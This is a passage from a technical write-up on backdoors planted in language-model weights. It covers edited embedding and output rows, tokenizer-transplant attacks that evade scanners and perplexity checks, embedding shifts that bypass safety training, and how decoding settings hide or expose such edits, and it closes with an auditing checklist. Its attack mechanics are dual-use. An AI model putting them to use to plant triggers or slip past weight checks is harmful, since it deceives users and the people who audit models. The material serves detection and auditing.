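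If the blocks instead add a vector as long as X's row, pointing along the second coordinate, the hidden state becomes $(3.16, 3.16, 0)$. The logit is then 9.5 for "cat" and 7.9 for X, so greedy decoding would end the run after one token. To find out which case applies, a checker can run the model on text that ends in the suspect token, record the running vector after the last block, and subtract the embedding row to get $r$.

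### Why untied models behave differently

In an untied model, a very long embedding row $e$ still dominates the hidden state, which then points along $e$, but X's logit depends on a separate output row $w$. The logit approaches $\sqrt{d}\,\lVert w \rVert \cos(e, w)$, so feedback depends on whether $e$ and $w$ point the same way.

In trained untied models, a token's embedding row and output row generally don't align. Lopardo and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the two rows for each token and found an average of 0.012 in the untied version of OLMo-1B and −0.001 in Pythia-2.8B. If $d = 4096$ and the output row has length 1, those cosines give logits of 0.8 and −0.06, compared with 64 in the tied case. Averages could hide individual tokens with well-aligned rows, but *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) compared the two rows token by token in several untied models and found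 them largely orthogonal.

The two matrices are still related. When Lopardo and colleagues fitted the best linear map from embedding rows to output rows, the average cosine rose to 0.57 in OLMo and 0.52 in Pythia. An untied model therefore stores partly similar information about a token in two different directions, and its blocks have to convert one into the other. Lengthening only the embedding row interferes with that conversion and is more likely to produce incoherent text than a run of X.

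To get the same feedback in an untied model, an editor would have to change the token's embedding row or its output row so that it points in the same direction as the other. This change is a detectable trace, because it makes the token's two rows far more alike than those of other tokens in the same model. An always-on edit to the output row alone can produce long runs without this feedback.

The two designs also differ in how similar the rows of unrelated tokens normally are. Guha calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of embedding rows in dozens of models, and used the mean plus two standard deviations as a threshold for incidental similarity. In most models the threshold was either below 0.1, so unrelated tokens had nearly perpendicular rows, or above 0.2. Nearly all the models above 0.2 had tied weights. Tying can't be the whole explanation, since a few tied models were in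 the low group and some untied ones in the high group. The threshold varies even within the Gemma 2 family, from 0.35 for the 2B model and 0.40 for the 9B model to 0.09 for the 27B model.

In the feedback calculation, tokens whose embedding rows are more similar to X's get higher logits. With a cosine of 0.4 and rows of equal length, another token would get 40% of X's logit in the limit, which still leaves X far ahead. Close variants of the same word, such as "cat" and "Cat", are much more similar than that, so their logits would be the closest to each other.

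Row lengths also differ between tied and untied embedding matrices. In OLMo-1B after 10,000 training steps, Lopardo and colleagues found that the lengths of the untied embedding rows clustered between about 0.8 and 1.0. In the untied output matrix and the tied matrix, length increased with token frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then declined. An unusually long row should therefore be easy to spot in an untied embedding matrix, while a row in a tied matrix is better compared with those of tokens of similar frequency. However, this was an early checkpoint, and embedding row lengths may vary more in a finished model.

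### Why a trigger has no simple formula

When X is the last token, $e$ is part of the running vector the model uses to choose the next token. But a trigger usually appears earlier in the text, where its row can affect the last position's running vector only through what attention copies across.

For a very small change $u$ to the trigger's row, calculus gives an approximation:

$$\Delta z_t \approx w_t \cdot J u$$

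Here $J$ is a matrix that describes how the final hidden state responds to small changes in the trigger's starting vector. It depends on every token in the text and on the trigger's position, so it has to be recalculated for each new sentence. It also combines the effects of all the layers. A model with 32 blocks makes 64 updates, one for each attention part and one for each feed-forward part, and multiplying out their effects gives $2^{64}$ terms, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$.

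Even an exactly computed $J$ gives inaccurate predictions for the larger changes that a working trigger tends to need. Changing the row changes how much later positions attend to the token, which feed-forward units activate, and how much each normalisation rescales the result. Doubling the change can therefore more than double the effect, less than double it, or change its direction.

One part of the effect is still easy to calculate in a tied model, where the edit also changes the trigger token's output row and so shifts its logit by $u \cdot h$ in every text. That shift may be hard to notice. If $u$ has no particular relation to $h$, the cosine between them is typically around $1/\sqrt{d}$ and $h$ has length $\sqrt{d}$, so the logit moves by roughly the length of $u$. A shift of 1 makes no practical difference to a token that starts at a probability of one in a million.

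A checker who has a reference checkpoint can measure the rest directly by copying the suspect row into the reference model and running that model with and without the change on the same texts. The differences in logits are the exact effect of that row on those texts.

### Experiments with triggers in the embedding matrix

The clearest demonstration is EP, which changes only the trigger word's embedding. Yang, Li and colleagues (*Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, 2021) tested it on BERT, an early transformer that they had trained to classify text. The trigger was a rare string such as "cf" or "mn", inserted once per 100 words. They found the new embedding with ordinary gradient training, keeping the rest of the model fixed.

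| Task | Target label on triggered texts, clean model | Target label on triggered texts, edited model | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | 8.96% | 100% | 92.55%, 92.55% |
| Long film reviews (IMDb) | 8.58% | 99.24% | 93.58%, 93.57% |
| Product reviews (Amazon) | 2.88% | 100% | 97.03%, 97.00% |
| Question and answer pairs (QNLI) | 0.12% | 100% | 91.56%, 91.56% |
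| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 0.06% | 100% | 91.41%, 91.38% |

Accuracy on clean texts hardly changed because they almost never contained the trigger. The attack also worked without examples of the victim's task. Vectors trained on Wikipedia sentences still had success rates between 98.6% and 100% on the three review tasks. Text length mattered more than task data. A vector trained on short film reviews worked on only 73% of the longer Amazon reviews, which fits the idea that one word has less influence on a longer text.

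Yang and colleagues gave the new vector the same length as the original, so measuring row lengths would not have exposed the edit. Comparing the weights with a trusted copy would have exposed it, because the row's direction changed. To check a model without a trusted copy, they suggested inserting each rare word into a small set of clean sentences and looking for a word that makes the model assign them all the same label.

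This experiment shows that one embedding row can control a classifier. Pushing a model that writes text to a chosen answer is harder, because it selects repeatedly from tens of thousands of tokens rather than once from a few labels. More recent work on larger models generally changes more than one row.

In *EmbedX*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: BLOOM, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2. They first fine-tuned each model to give the attacker's answer whenever its inputs included a certain learned vector. They then moved the embedding rows of chosen words close to that vector. The embedding edit only determined which words triggered the behavior that the transformer blocks had already learned during fine-tuning.

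This made new triggers very quick to add. Across four classification datasets, the initial training took between 27 minutes and 1 hour 43 minutes. Each additional trigger took 0.31 to 0.72 seconds, compared with 153 to 589 seconds for retraining with an older poisoning method, and success was 100% in every case. With ten common words as triggers for Llama 3, including "truck", "report" and "balance", success was 98–99%, and the model gave the attacker's answer without a trigger about 1% of the time. In Yan and colleagues' comparison, Yang and colleagues' older single-vector method succeeded 72.5% of the time and EmbedX 99%.

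The evidence that the backdoor survives further fine-tuning is less convincing. After fine-tuning on 3,000 more examples, attack success fell from 100% to 87%, but accuracy on clean inputs fell from 96% to 48%, which makes this test a poor model of what a careful user would do. The result at 1,000 examples is more informative because clean accuracy stayed at 96%. Attack success also stayed at 100%.

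Yan and colleagues also tried removing words whose embeddings had unusual variance before the model processed a prompt. This lowered the attack's success rate to between 72% and 86%, depending on the dataset, and reduced accuracy by at most 3 points. They didn't test comparing the weights with a trusted copy, but the attack changes both the blocks and the trigger words' embedding rows, so the weight difference should show both changes.

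Some attacks on embeddings don't change the weights. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding Poisoning*, used code shipped alongside the model to shift the vectors for selected words after the model looked them up. On 150 harmful requests, the shifts bypassed the safety training of six open models 96.43% of the time on average. The models still refused when the shifts were small, and their answers drifted off topic when the shifts were large, so the effect was far from proportional to the size of the shift.

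A weight comparison would find nothing here because every stored number is unchanged. A check would need to examine the code in the model repository instead. Loading the same weights with a trusted implementation, without the uploader's code, should remove the effect.

### A token that becomes prominent in another model

A row that is harmless in the model where someone plants it (the donor) can also produce a harmful row in another model (the recipient) when developers combine the two and their vocabularies differ. The recipient has no row for a token that exists only in the donor, so a tool has to construct one. A common method, called tokenizer transplant, writes the donor's row for that token as a weighted sum of the donor's rows for tokens that both models share, then applies the same weights to the recipient's rows for those shared tokens.

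The two models arrange their tokens differently, so the same weights can produce a row that has little effect in one model and a strong effect in the other. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places*, planted tokens that exploit this difference. The new row overlapped little with the main directions in which the donor's hidden states vary, but in the recipient it pointed close to the average hidden state, the direction for which the output-row calculation predicts an always-on effect.

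Liu, Yu and colleagues tested 65 donor–recipient pairs and measured how many generated texts contained the token at least once. Each test used 256 prompts from one of three sets (general instructions, reading comprehension and school mathematics), with answers of up to 256 tokens. In 10 of the 20 possible pairings of five small models, the token appeared in at least half of the recipient's texts on one or more prompt sets and in at most 5% of the donor's. In two pairs it never appeared in either model's texts. They also tried giving the token a random row and an unusually long random row in two pairs, and it never appeared in the recipient's output.

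A token with a constant probability of only 0.27% at each step would appear at least once in half of 256-token texts. The planted token's share of the output is therefore a better measure of how dominant it was, and that share varied widely. SmolLM2-1.7B, with a row from Qwen2-0.5B, produced only the planted token. Ministral-3B, with a row from Gemma-2-9B, included it in 96.5% of texts, and it made up 23.5% of the tokens in those texts.

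The donor showed little sign of the edit. Ministral-3B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 93.86 to 93.90 when it was the donor for Qwen2-0.5B. One Gemma-2-2B checkpoint could serve as the donor for 13 recipients, each with its own planted row. The token appeared in more than 99% of texts on average for eight of the recipients, but never in more than 3% of the donor's texts.

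The attack sometimes did obvious damage to the recipient model. Qwen2-0.5B's perplexity was 43 after a clean transplant from Ministral-3B and 735 after the attack. But when Gemma-2-2B received a row from Qwen3-0.6B, its perplexity rose only from 28.4 to 28.8, even though the token appeared in up to 88% of its texts. An ordinary quality test would miss an attack like this one.

#### Fine-tuning and merging

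Liu, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned two of the compromised recipient models with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. They attached these matrices to the attention and feed-forward layers, so the planted row never changed. Fine-tuning could help only by moving the hidden states away from that row.

| Recipient and training data | General instructions | Mathematics | Continuing Wikipedia text |
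|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B, instructions | 3% | 70% | 99% |
| Qwen2-0.5B, mathematics | 64% | 0% | 96% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, instructions | 3% | 3% | 87% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, mathematics | 80% | 1% | 94% |

The percentages are the share of texts that contained the token after fine-tuning. Liu, Yu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly suppresses the token on prompts like the training data. That describes Qwen2 well, but in Qwen3, training on instructions also suppressed the token on several other kinds of prompt, though not on Wikipedia text. Both recipients' rows came from Ministral-3B, and the attack had sharply raised perplexity in both, so a subtler edit might respond differently to fine-tuning.

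Merging had even less effect. Liu, Yu and colleagues merged two compromised recipients with related clean models, using three common ways of averaging weights. The clean models had no row for the planted token, so merging copied that row exactly. The token still appeared in at least 99.6% of texts on every prompt set. Averaging the blocks changed the hidden states, but not enough to stop them from aligning with the row.

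#### What the Magikarp tool found

Magikarp is a scanner that looks for tokens a model has barely learned. The version that Liu, Yu and colleagues ran flags a token if its embedding row is among the shortest 1% in the vocabulary, or if the row points in nearly the same direction as the average row of known unused tokens. Across the 20 small-model pairs, the length test flagged five planted tokens and missed the other 15, and the direction test flagged none.

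Even a correct length flag is weak evidence, because the test flags 1% of all tokens by design, or about 1,500 in a vocabulary of 150,000. The poor result isn't surprising, since a planted row needn't resemble an unused one, but it means that a clean Magikarp scan of a donor is little help in predicting what its tokens will do after a transplant.

The recipient is the better place to check. The planted token in these experiments was visibly added to the vocabulary, so a checker could list every row the transplant created and calculate each row's logit on hidden states from ordinary text. Rows for reserved or supposedly unused tokens need the same check, because the effect depends on the row's values, not the token's text.

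## Checking whether the token still dominates under other decoding settings

Two programs can load the same edited weights and write very different texts because they use different rules to choose a token from the logits. A checker who sees a page filled with one token needs to know how much of that comes from the weights and how much from the decoding settings. The checker can calculate this for a single step. For example, the edited toy model's logits at the end of the text about cats are 10 for X, 8 for "cat", 7 for "the" and 4 for "dog". Softmax gives X 84.2% of the probability, "cat" 11.4%, "the" 4.2% and "dog" 0.2%.

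### Settings that keep the top token on top

Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest logit. It outputs X here, where X's logit is 2 higher than that of "cat", but it would also output X if the difference were 0.01. A greedy test therefore shows which token ranks first but not by how much.

Temperature, $T$, divides every logit before softmax:

$$p_t = \frac{\exp(z_t/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

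Sampling at temperature $T$ divides the logit gap between the dominant token X and any other token by $T$. A temperature below 1 increases X's share of the probability and a temperature above 1 reduces it, but no positive temperature changes the order of the tokens.

Three other settings discard unlikely tokens before the random draw. Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a given fraction of the top token's.

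| Setting | Tokens left | Probability of X | Chance of 20 X's in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | X | 100% | 100% |
| Temperature 0.5 | all four | 98.0% | 66% |
| Temperature 1 | all four | 84.2% | 3% |
| Temperature 2 | all four | 60.9% | 0.005% |
| Top-k of 2 | X, cat | 88.1% | 8% |
| Top-p of 0.8 | X | 100% | 100% |
| Min-p of 0.1 | X, cat | 88.1% | 8% |

The last three rows use a temperature of 1, and the last column assumes the same probabilities at every step.

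Truncation never lowers the probability of the top token. If the discarded tokens had a total probability of $r$, the program divides the remaining probabilities by $1-r$, so the top token's probability goes from $p$ to $p/(1-r)$, which is at least $p$. This applies to top-k, top-p and min-p because all of them keep the most probable token.

Truncation can also make a weak edit look strong. If an edit gives the target token a probability of 18% and the next most likely token has 17%, a top-k of 2 raises the target to 51%. If the target ranks second, truncation may hide it. A target with 30%, behind a token with 60%, is never sampled at a top-p of 0.5. A check for a raised token should therefore include a run without truncation.

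When a program combines these settings, the result depends on the order in which it applies them. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing chatbots' brand recommendations by asking the same question many times, describes the usual order, which applies temperature first. With a temperature of 2 and a top-p of 0.8, X has 60.9% and "cat" 22.4% after the temperature step. Top-p then keeps both, and X ends up with 73%. If the program applied top-p first, only X would remain.

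The toy vocabulary understates the effect of high temperatures. Suppose a real model has 50,000 other tokens, each with a logit 12 below the target's. The target then has a probability of 76% at temperature 1 and less than 1% at temperature 2, although it still ranks first. An unedited model's top-ranked token would lose probability in the same way, so the checker can learn little from a target that disappears at temperature 2.

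Beam search keeps several partial texts and returns the one with the highest total probability. If the probabilities are the same at every step, the best text consists entirely of X. In a real model, beam search can drop the most probable token at one step if all of its continuations have low probability. For example, a start with probability 0.5 whose best continuation has probability 0.1 scores 0.05, while a start with probability 0.4 whose best continuation has probability 0.9 scores 0.36. A strong always-on edit makes this unlikely, because X also has a high probability at the next step.

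Speculative decoding saves time by having a small draft model propose tokens for the main model to check. In its exact form, it accepts a proposed token with probability $p/q$, capped at 1, where $p$ is the main model's probability for that token and $q$ is the draft model's. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens for which $p > q$. The output tokens follow the main model's probabilities exactly, so X keeps its 84.2% even if the draft model almost never proposes it.

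The edit slows speculative decoding when the draft model is the unedited toy model. The edited main model accepts only 16% of the draft model's proposals, compared with 100% before the edit. An unexpectedly low acceptance rate is therefore a reason to inspect the weights, though a poorly matched draft model would also lower the rate.

### Settings that can push the token out of first place

Some settings change the logits of particular tokens, and these can break X's dominance.

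A repetition penalty above 1 lowers the logit of every token that has already appeared, dividing it by the penalty if it is positive and multiplying it by the penalty if it is negative. With a penalty of 1.3, the logit of X falls from 10 to 7.7, below the 8 of "cat". Greedy decoding then picks "cat", and random sampling picks X 35% of the time.

The interruption can last just one token. Once "cat" has appeared, the penalty lowers its logit to 6.2. The penalty applies only once, however often a token has appeared, so X's logit falls no further. It stays above the highest unpenalised logit, which is 7 for "the". Greedy decoding would therefore write X, then "cat", then X without end. Many programs also penalise tokens that appear in the prompt, so if the text about cats contains "cat", X never loses first place.

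The effect of a repetition penalty also depends on the overall level of the logits, which softmax ignores. Adding 20 to all four logits changes no probability, but the penalty would then lower X from 30 to 23.1, below all three of the other tokens. If X has a positive logit and every other token has a negative one, no repetition penalty can move X out of first place. The same penalty can therefore displace X in one model but not in another with the same logit gap.

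A frequency penalty subtracts a fixed amount from a token's logit for each time the token has appeared. At 0.5 per use, X ties with "cat" after four uses and falls below it after five. A target that leads by 15 would stay ahead until it had been used 30 times. Other tokens are also penalized as they are used, so X keeps reappearing, but the gap between its count and theirs stops growing.

A presence penalty is subtracted only once, however many times a token has been used. A penalty of 1.5 lowers X's score to 8.5, but X still ranks first, with a probability of 54%. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, allows a presence penalty of at most 2, according to *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), so in vLLM the penalty can't move a token out of first place if it leads by more than 2. vLLM also subtracts the penalty before dividing by the temperature, so the number of uses or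 the size of penalty needed to move a token out of first place is the same at every temperature.

That order also helps to recognise an edit to the gains of the final normalisation. If the normalisation feeds only the output projection, multiplying all the gains by a factor $s$ multiplies every logit by $s$. A model edited with $s = 0.6$ and sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and a presence penalty of 1.5 behaves exactly like the unedited model at a temperature of 1.0 and a penalty of 2.5.

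*Same Fix, Different Weights* repeats the weight-space programming experiments with Anthropic's model Claude as the editor and uses this equivalence as a control. Some of its edits combined a change to the gains with changes to particular tokens. The token changes added nothing measurable to the effect of the changed gains on a test of following instructions, but they did on mathematics. A checker with a reference checkpoint can make the same comparison by running that checkpoint at the matching temperature and penalty.

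A no-repeat rule forbids any sequence of a given length from occurring twice. With a length of three, the target token X can appear at most three times in a row, but greedy decoding can still write two X's, another token, two more X's, a different token, and so on. With a large vocabulary, X would make up about two-thirds of the text. A checker who looks only for long runs would miss this, so it is better to measure X's share of all tokens.

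A logit bias adds a chosen number to one token's logit, and a strongly negative value such as −100 effectively bans the token. Banning is both a useful test and a remedy because an edit to one output row doesn't change the other logits. In the toy model, banning X essentially restores the original probabilities of the other three tokens. This also works in a tied model, because a token that never appears in the text can't affect the model's predictions through its embedding row.

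Even when one token dominates, the alternatives can usually still be found among the top tokens. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) examined chatbots' token probabilities under prompts designed to defeat their safety training. Even where "Sure" was by far the most probable token, words that begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", remained among the top tokens.

### From one step to a whole text

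An edit can ruin a text without producing an unbroken run of X's. If each step has an 84.2% chance of producing X, 20 X's in a row are unlikely (3%, compared with 99.6% when the chance is 99.98%), but about 17 of the 20 tokens would still be X.

These figures are for a fixed hidden state, but in a real model the state changes with every token. The tokens already generated can strengthen a run of the same token or end it, so a penalty that works in these calculations may fail in practice.

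*Resource Consumption Red-Teaming for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives an example from unedited models that read both images and text. Crafted inputs made these models repeat a token. That token had the highest probability at every step, and its lead over the second token grew as the text went on. Even at a higher temperature, the alternatives had almost no chance of being sampled. A repetition penalty lowered the repeated token's score slightly at first, but the effect of the growing context soon outweighed it. By the calculation above, at least the frequency penalty should have a lasting effect, because it also grows, but the paper's results on this point do not include a test of it.

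Models also repeat themselves without any tampering or crafted input, especially under greedy decoding. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) built a small text generator and measured the share of 16-character stretches that had already occurred in the same sample. It was 64% under greedy decoding and 4% at a temperature of 0.5. The model was very small and the test used only three prompts, but the result shows that mild sampling can sharply reduce ordinary looping. The output of an always-on edit with a large logit gap would hardly change at a temperature of 0.5, because temperatures below 1 favour the top token.

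Sampling doesn't always stop ordinary repetition, though. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) gave models texts that already contained a few repeated cycles and found that top-p sampling did not prevent more repetition. The repeated text often differed from the greedy version, with a similarity score below 0.5 out of 1. But when examples in the prompt had induced the repetition, the sampled text could match the greedy text closely even at high values of $p$. The checker should therefore vary the prompt as well as the settings, because an ordinary loop repeats something from its own context, while an always-on edit produces the same token whatever the prompt.

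### What experiments have measured

No published study appears to vary the decoding settings on a model whose output or embedding row was edited to make its token dominate. In the closest study, *BitHydra*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) edited an output row to suppress its token instead. They changed one to four bits in the row of the end-of-text token so that models would keep writing, then measured how many answers to 100 ordinary prompts reached the limit of 2,048 tokens.

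| Model | Average length before the edit | At the limit, low temperature | At the limit, temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 260 tokens | 100% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 384 tokens | 98% | 84% |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 206 tokens | 97% | 90% |

The effect weakened at higher temperatures, as the formula predicts, because a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be sampled. The drop for Llama looks larger than it is, since 71% would correspond to a chance of stopping of only about 1 in 6,000 per token if that chance were the same at every step. These percentages don't carry over to a raised token, because it has to be chosen at nearly every step, which is a harder condition to meet.

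In *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of settings on Phi-3.5-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model whose router sends each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks, called experts. To imitate a change to the router's weights, they disabled 16 experts associated with ending a text, then compared the altered and unaltered models on four tasks.

| Settings | Unaltered model ended its answer | Altered model ended its answer |
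|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 96–100% | 30–53% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 96–100% | 35–60% |
| Temperature 1.0 | 96–100% | 37–61% |
| Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.9 | 96–100% | 22–61% |
| Greedy, repetition penalty 1.3 | 28–60% | 2–6% |
| Temperature 0.7, repetition penalty 1.3 | 15–47% | 0–4% |

The damage persisted in every row. With a penalty of 1.3, the unaltered model's average greedy answer on film reviews grew from 50 tokens to 437. Anyone who tested only the suspect model at that setting could have mistaken this effect for tampering, so a clean model has to be tested under the same settings.

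Most other measurements come from backdoors planted through training data. They test the idea that a large logit gap protects a behaviour from changes in decoding, but they don't show what an edited row would do. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, trained three models to summarise code. The attack was meant to make the models give one fixed sentence as the summary whenever the code contained a trigger. The researchers varied the share of poisoned training examples and then the decoding settings.

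With 0.5% or 5% of the examples poisoned, attack success stayed above 94% and varied by less than one percentage point across temperatures from 0 to 1.2 and top-k values from 1 to 50. With 0.05% poisoned (5 examples out of 10,000), success fell steadily as the temperature rose, and for CodeT5 it nearly halved with two of the three kinds of trigger. Success was highest with greedy decoding ($k = 1$), and the step from $k = 1$ to $k = 2$ accounted for an average of 52% of the total decline up to $k = 50$. This suggests that the target token had only one or two likely alternatives in these weakly poisoned models. A top-p of 0.9 gave much the same results as greedy decoding, because the target alone often had more than 90% of the probability.

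This study counted only the exact target sentence as a success, so small drops in each word's probability compound. If each of 11 words lost 6% of its probability, the whole sentence would appear about half as often.

Wang, Yang and colleagues suggest using the highest suitable temperature to reduce the risk from backdoors, but this is poor protection because in their own results it worked only on backdoors that were already weak. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) found that attack success in Llama 2 7B fell only from 99.6% under greedy decoding to 98.1% at a temperature of 1.0, while accuracy on clean inputs fell by more, from 16.8% to 12.3%. In *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026), four backdoors remained active at all temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2, with a top-p of 0.95 and a mild repetition penalty of 1.05.

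An attack's success rate can be similar across decoding settings even if it is low. *PoisonForge* (2026) tested three poisoned models and found average success rates of 38.4% with greedy decoding and 38.9% with sampling at a temperature of 0.7. These averages may combine prompts where the attack nearly always works with prompts where it nearly always fails, and changing the decoding settings would have little effect on either kind.

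Higher temperatures can also help an attacker. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) poisoned OLMo-1B so that its answers would mention a chosen subject. Raising the temperature from 0.25 to 0.8 increased the success rate from 9% to 16% for one subject, from 36% to 47% for another and from 24% to 37% for a third. This fits the formula if the wanted words were often likely but not the most likely, since more randomness then makes the model choose them more often. Yuan and colleagues likewise found that their shifted embeddings had less effect at lower temperatures. A model can therefore pass a test that uses greedy decoding and still noticeably favour a token when sampling.

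Studies of weight edits have rarely checked whether the token still dominates under other decoding settings. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues kept the decoding code fixed and scored their backdoors by which of two labels, "Positive" or "Negative", was more probable as the next token. Temperature can't change that order, so the average success rate of 99.2% would be the same at any temperature. It doesn't measure how often a user who samples freely would see the attacker's label, because other tokens can also be sampled.

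The result also depends on how samples are counted. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examined tests that sample a model many times per prompt and count a success if any sample is harmful. For Llama 2 13B Chat, the success rate of a single sample hardly changed across decoding settings, but the any-sample rate became very high at high temperatures because fewer prompts had almost no chance of a harmful answer. The same could happen if a checker counted a suspect token as present whenever any sample contained it. If the token appears in 2% of texts, a checker who draws 50 texts has a 64% chance of seeing it at least once. The figures to compare across settings are the share of texts that contain the token and the token's share of all tokens.

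### Which settings to run

A checker can do much of this work without sampling. One pass of the model over a text gives the logits for the next token, and the checker can use them to calculate the effect of any temperature, truncation, penalty or bias setting at that step. The checker should record the logit gap at the end of many different texts, then generate longer texts to see what happens when the hidden state changes.

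Every decoding setting needs an explicit value, because model repositories often include a file of defaults that programs load automatically. The clean model for comparison should be the reference checkpoint if one exists, and otherwise a related model of similar size.

| Run | Settings | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Greedy, no penalties | Whether the target is first |
| 2 | Temperature 1, no truncation, no penalties | How much probability it has |
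| 3 | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95 | What an ordinary user would see |
| 4 | Greedy, repetition penalty 1.3 | Whether a common remedy hides it |
| 5 | Greedy, frequency penalty 0.5 | Roughly how large its lead is |
| 6 | Runs 1 and 2 again with the target banned | Whether the rest of the model still works |

If the target fills the text in runs 1 to 3 on unrelated prompts while the clean model writes normally, the target's logit gap is large and the cause is in the weights or the software that loads them. Loading both models with the same trusted program distinguishes the two. Run 5 gives a rough measure of the gap. If the target appears 30 times before any other token, the gap was about 15, provided the hidden state stayed much the same.

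A token that fills the text in run 1 but is uncommon in run 2 is only slightly more probable than many other tokens. Either a weak edit or ordinary looping could cause this, and comparing the outputs for different prompts will usually show which. If each prompt leads to a different repeated phrase, looping is more likely. If the same token keeps appearing in response to unrelated prompts, the checker should examine that token's rows.

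The reverse pattern, in which run 1 looks normal but the target token appears unusually often in run 2, suggests that something has raised the token's probability without making it the most likely token. Comparison with the clean model is essential here because common words appear often in any model's output.

A change in run 4 is weak evidence by itself. The penalty can hide a strong edit if the logits are high overall, or leave a weak one visible if the competing tokens have also appeared. It can also degrade a clean model's output. Run 4 is mainly useful when a user has reported normal output from a service that applies such a penalty by default.

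Run 6, which bans the token, helps locate the change. If that token was the only problem, the text should return to normal, and the remaining logits should match the reference checkpoint's on the same input. That result would point to a change in the token's rows or bias. If the text is still poor, or a second token takes over, the change extends beyond them.

An edit can damage a model without being an attack. *Enhancing Data Privacy in Large Language Models through Private Association Editing* (2024) edited GPT-J to make it forget private email addresses. With one editing method, MEMIT, the edited model performed similarly under greedy decoding and beam search. Two other methods damaged the model, which could then produce strings such as "mailmailmail" instead of the intended replacement address. A decoding test alone couldn't have distinguished these privacy edits from an attack.

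If all six runs look normal, a strong always-on edit is unlikely for the kinds of text the checker used. The runs provide almost no evidence about whether the model has a triggered edit.

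## Edits that act only when a trigger is present

A triggered edit has to raise the target's logit above all others when the trigger is present and leave it nearly unchanged otherwise. Editing a row of the output projection can do this only if texts with and without the trigger already produce suitably different final hidden states. Most of the recent triggered edits instead change the last transformer block and leave the output projection untouched.

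### What an output row can detect

Adding a vector $u$ to the target's output row raises its logit by $u \cdot h$. Suppose the rise has to be at least 15 in every triggered context and at most 5 in every other context:

$$u \cdot h \ge 15 \ \text{(trigger present)}, \qquad u \cdot h \le 5 \ \text{(trigger absent)}$$

The flat boundary $u \cdot h = 10$ then separates all the triggered hidden states from all the ordinary ones. States that a flat boundary can divide this way are called linearly separable. If the triggered and ordinary states are not linearly separable, no output row can meet both conditions. Changing the output bias doesn't help, because the bias adds the same amount for triggered and ordinary states.

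In the toy model, suppose a trigger word moves the hidden state to the midpoint between the cat state, $A = (4, 2, 0)$, and the dog state, $B = (4, 0, 2)$. The final normalisation restores the length, giving $(4.22, 1.05, 1.05)$. For any $u$, the rise at this point is 1.054 times the average of the rises at $A$ and $B$. If the edit adds 12 with the trigger, it must therefore add about 11.4 or more in at least one of the two ordinary texts. X needs only 10 to win in that text, so it wins there even without the trigger.

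Suppose the trigger instead moves the state to $(2, 4, 0)$. The vector $u = (-2, 4, 4)$ adds 12 at this state and zero at $A$ and $B$. X's logit rises from −1 to 11, above the 10 for "cat". This vector has length 6, while the always-on vector $(3, 0, 0)$ added the same 12 with length 3. The triggered edit needs a longer vector because it can act only on the part of the hidden state that ordinary texts lack. In a model with $d = 4096$ and hidden states of length 64, if that part makes up 30% of the length, raising a logit by 15 requires an added vector of length at least 0.78, more than three times the 0.23 needed by a vector aligned with $h$. A triggered edit to an output row should therefore be easier to see in the weights than an always-on edit of the same strength.

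Training shapes the final hidden state to predict the next token, so that state may contain little information about a word irrelevant to that prediction. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, measured how much of this information is present slightly earlier, in the running vector just before the last block's feed-forward part. Their triggers were either a phrase in the user's request ("This task is for Livia.") or an ordinary string that appeared during the task, such as "django". In three open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters, a linear classifier distinguished triggered from ordinary contexts with over 96% accuracy.

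That is good evidence of approximate separation, but a working backdoor needs greater accuracy. If the errors fell evenly on both classes, 96% accuracy would mean 40 false alarms per 1,000 ordinary contexts. The test was also easier for strings that turned up during the task, because those contexts ended on the trigger's last token and the classifier could rely partly on the token that the model had just processed. When Zeng and colleagues cut the contexts before the trigger, a retrained classifier still did better than chance, so the surrounding task also contained some information about the class.

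### Why recent edits sit in the last block

A feed-forward part consists of thousands of units called neurons. In most current models, each neuron has three weight vectors, here called $g$, $q$ and $v$. It takes the normalised running vector $x$, computes a single number $a$, and adds $a\,v$ to the running vector:

$$a = \mathrm{silu}(g \cdot x)\,(q \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{silu}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

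The silu function works as a soft gate. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and moves large negative ones close to zero. For example, 6 becomes 5.99 and −6 becomes −0.015.

The product $g \cdot x$ is linear, so triggered and ordinary contexts still have to be linearly separable at this point in the model. The gate's advantage over editing an output row is that it has little effect on ordinary texts. Suppose the product with some direction is 6 with the trigger and −6 without it. An output row edited along that direction would lower the target's logit by 6 in ordinary texts. Nobody would notice if the target were a rare string, but a common word such as "Sports" would almost disappear from the model's writing. The gate reduces the −6 to almost zero, so the word keeps its normal probability.

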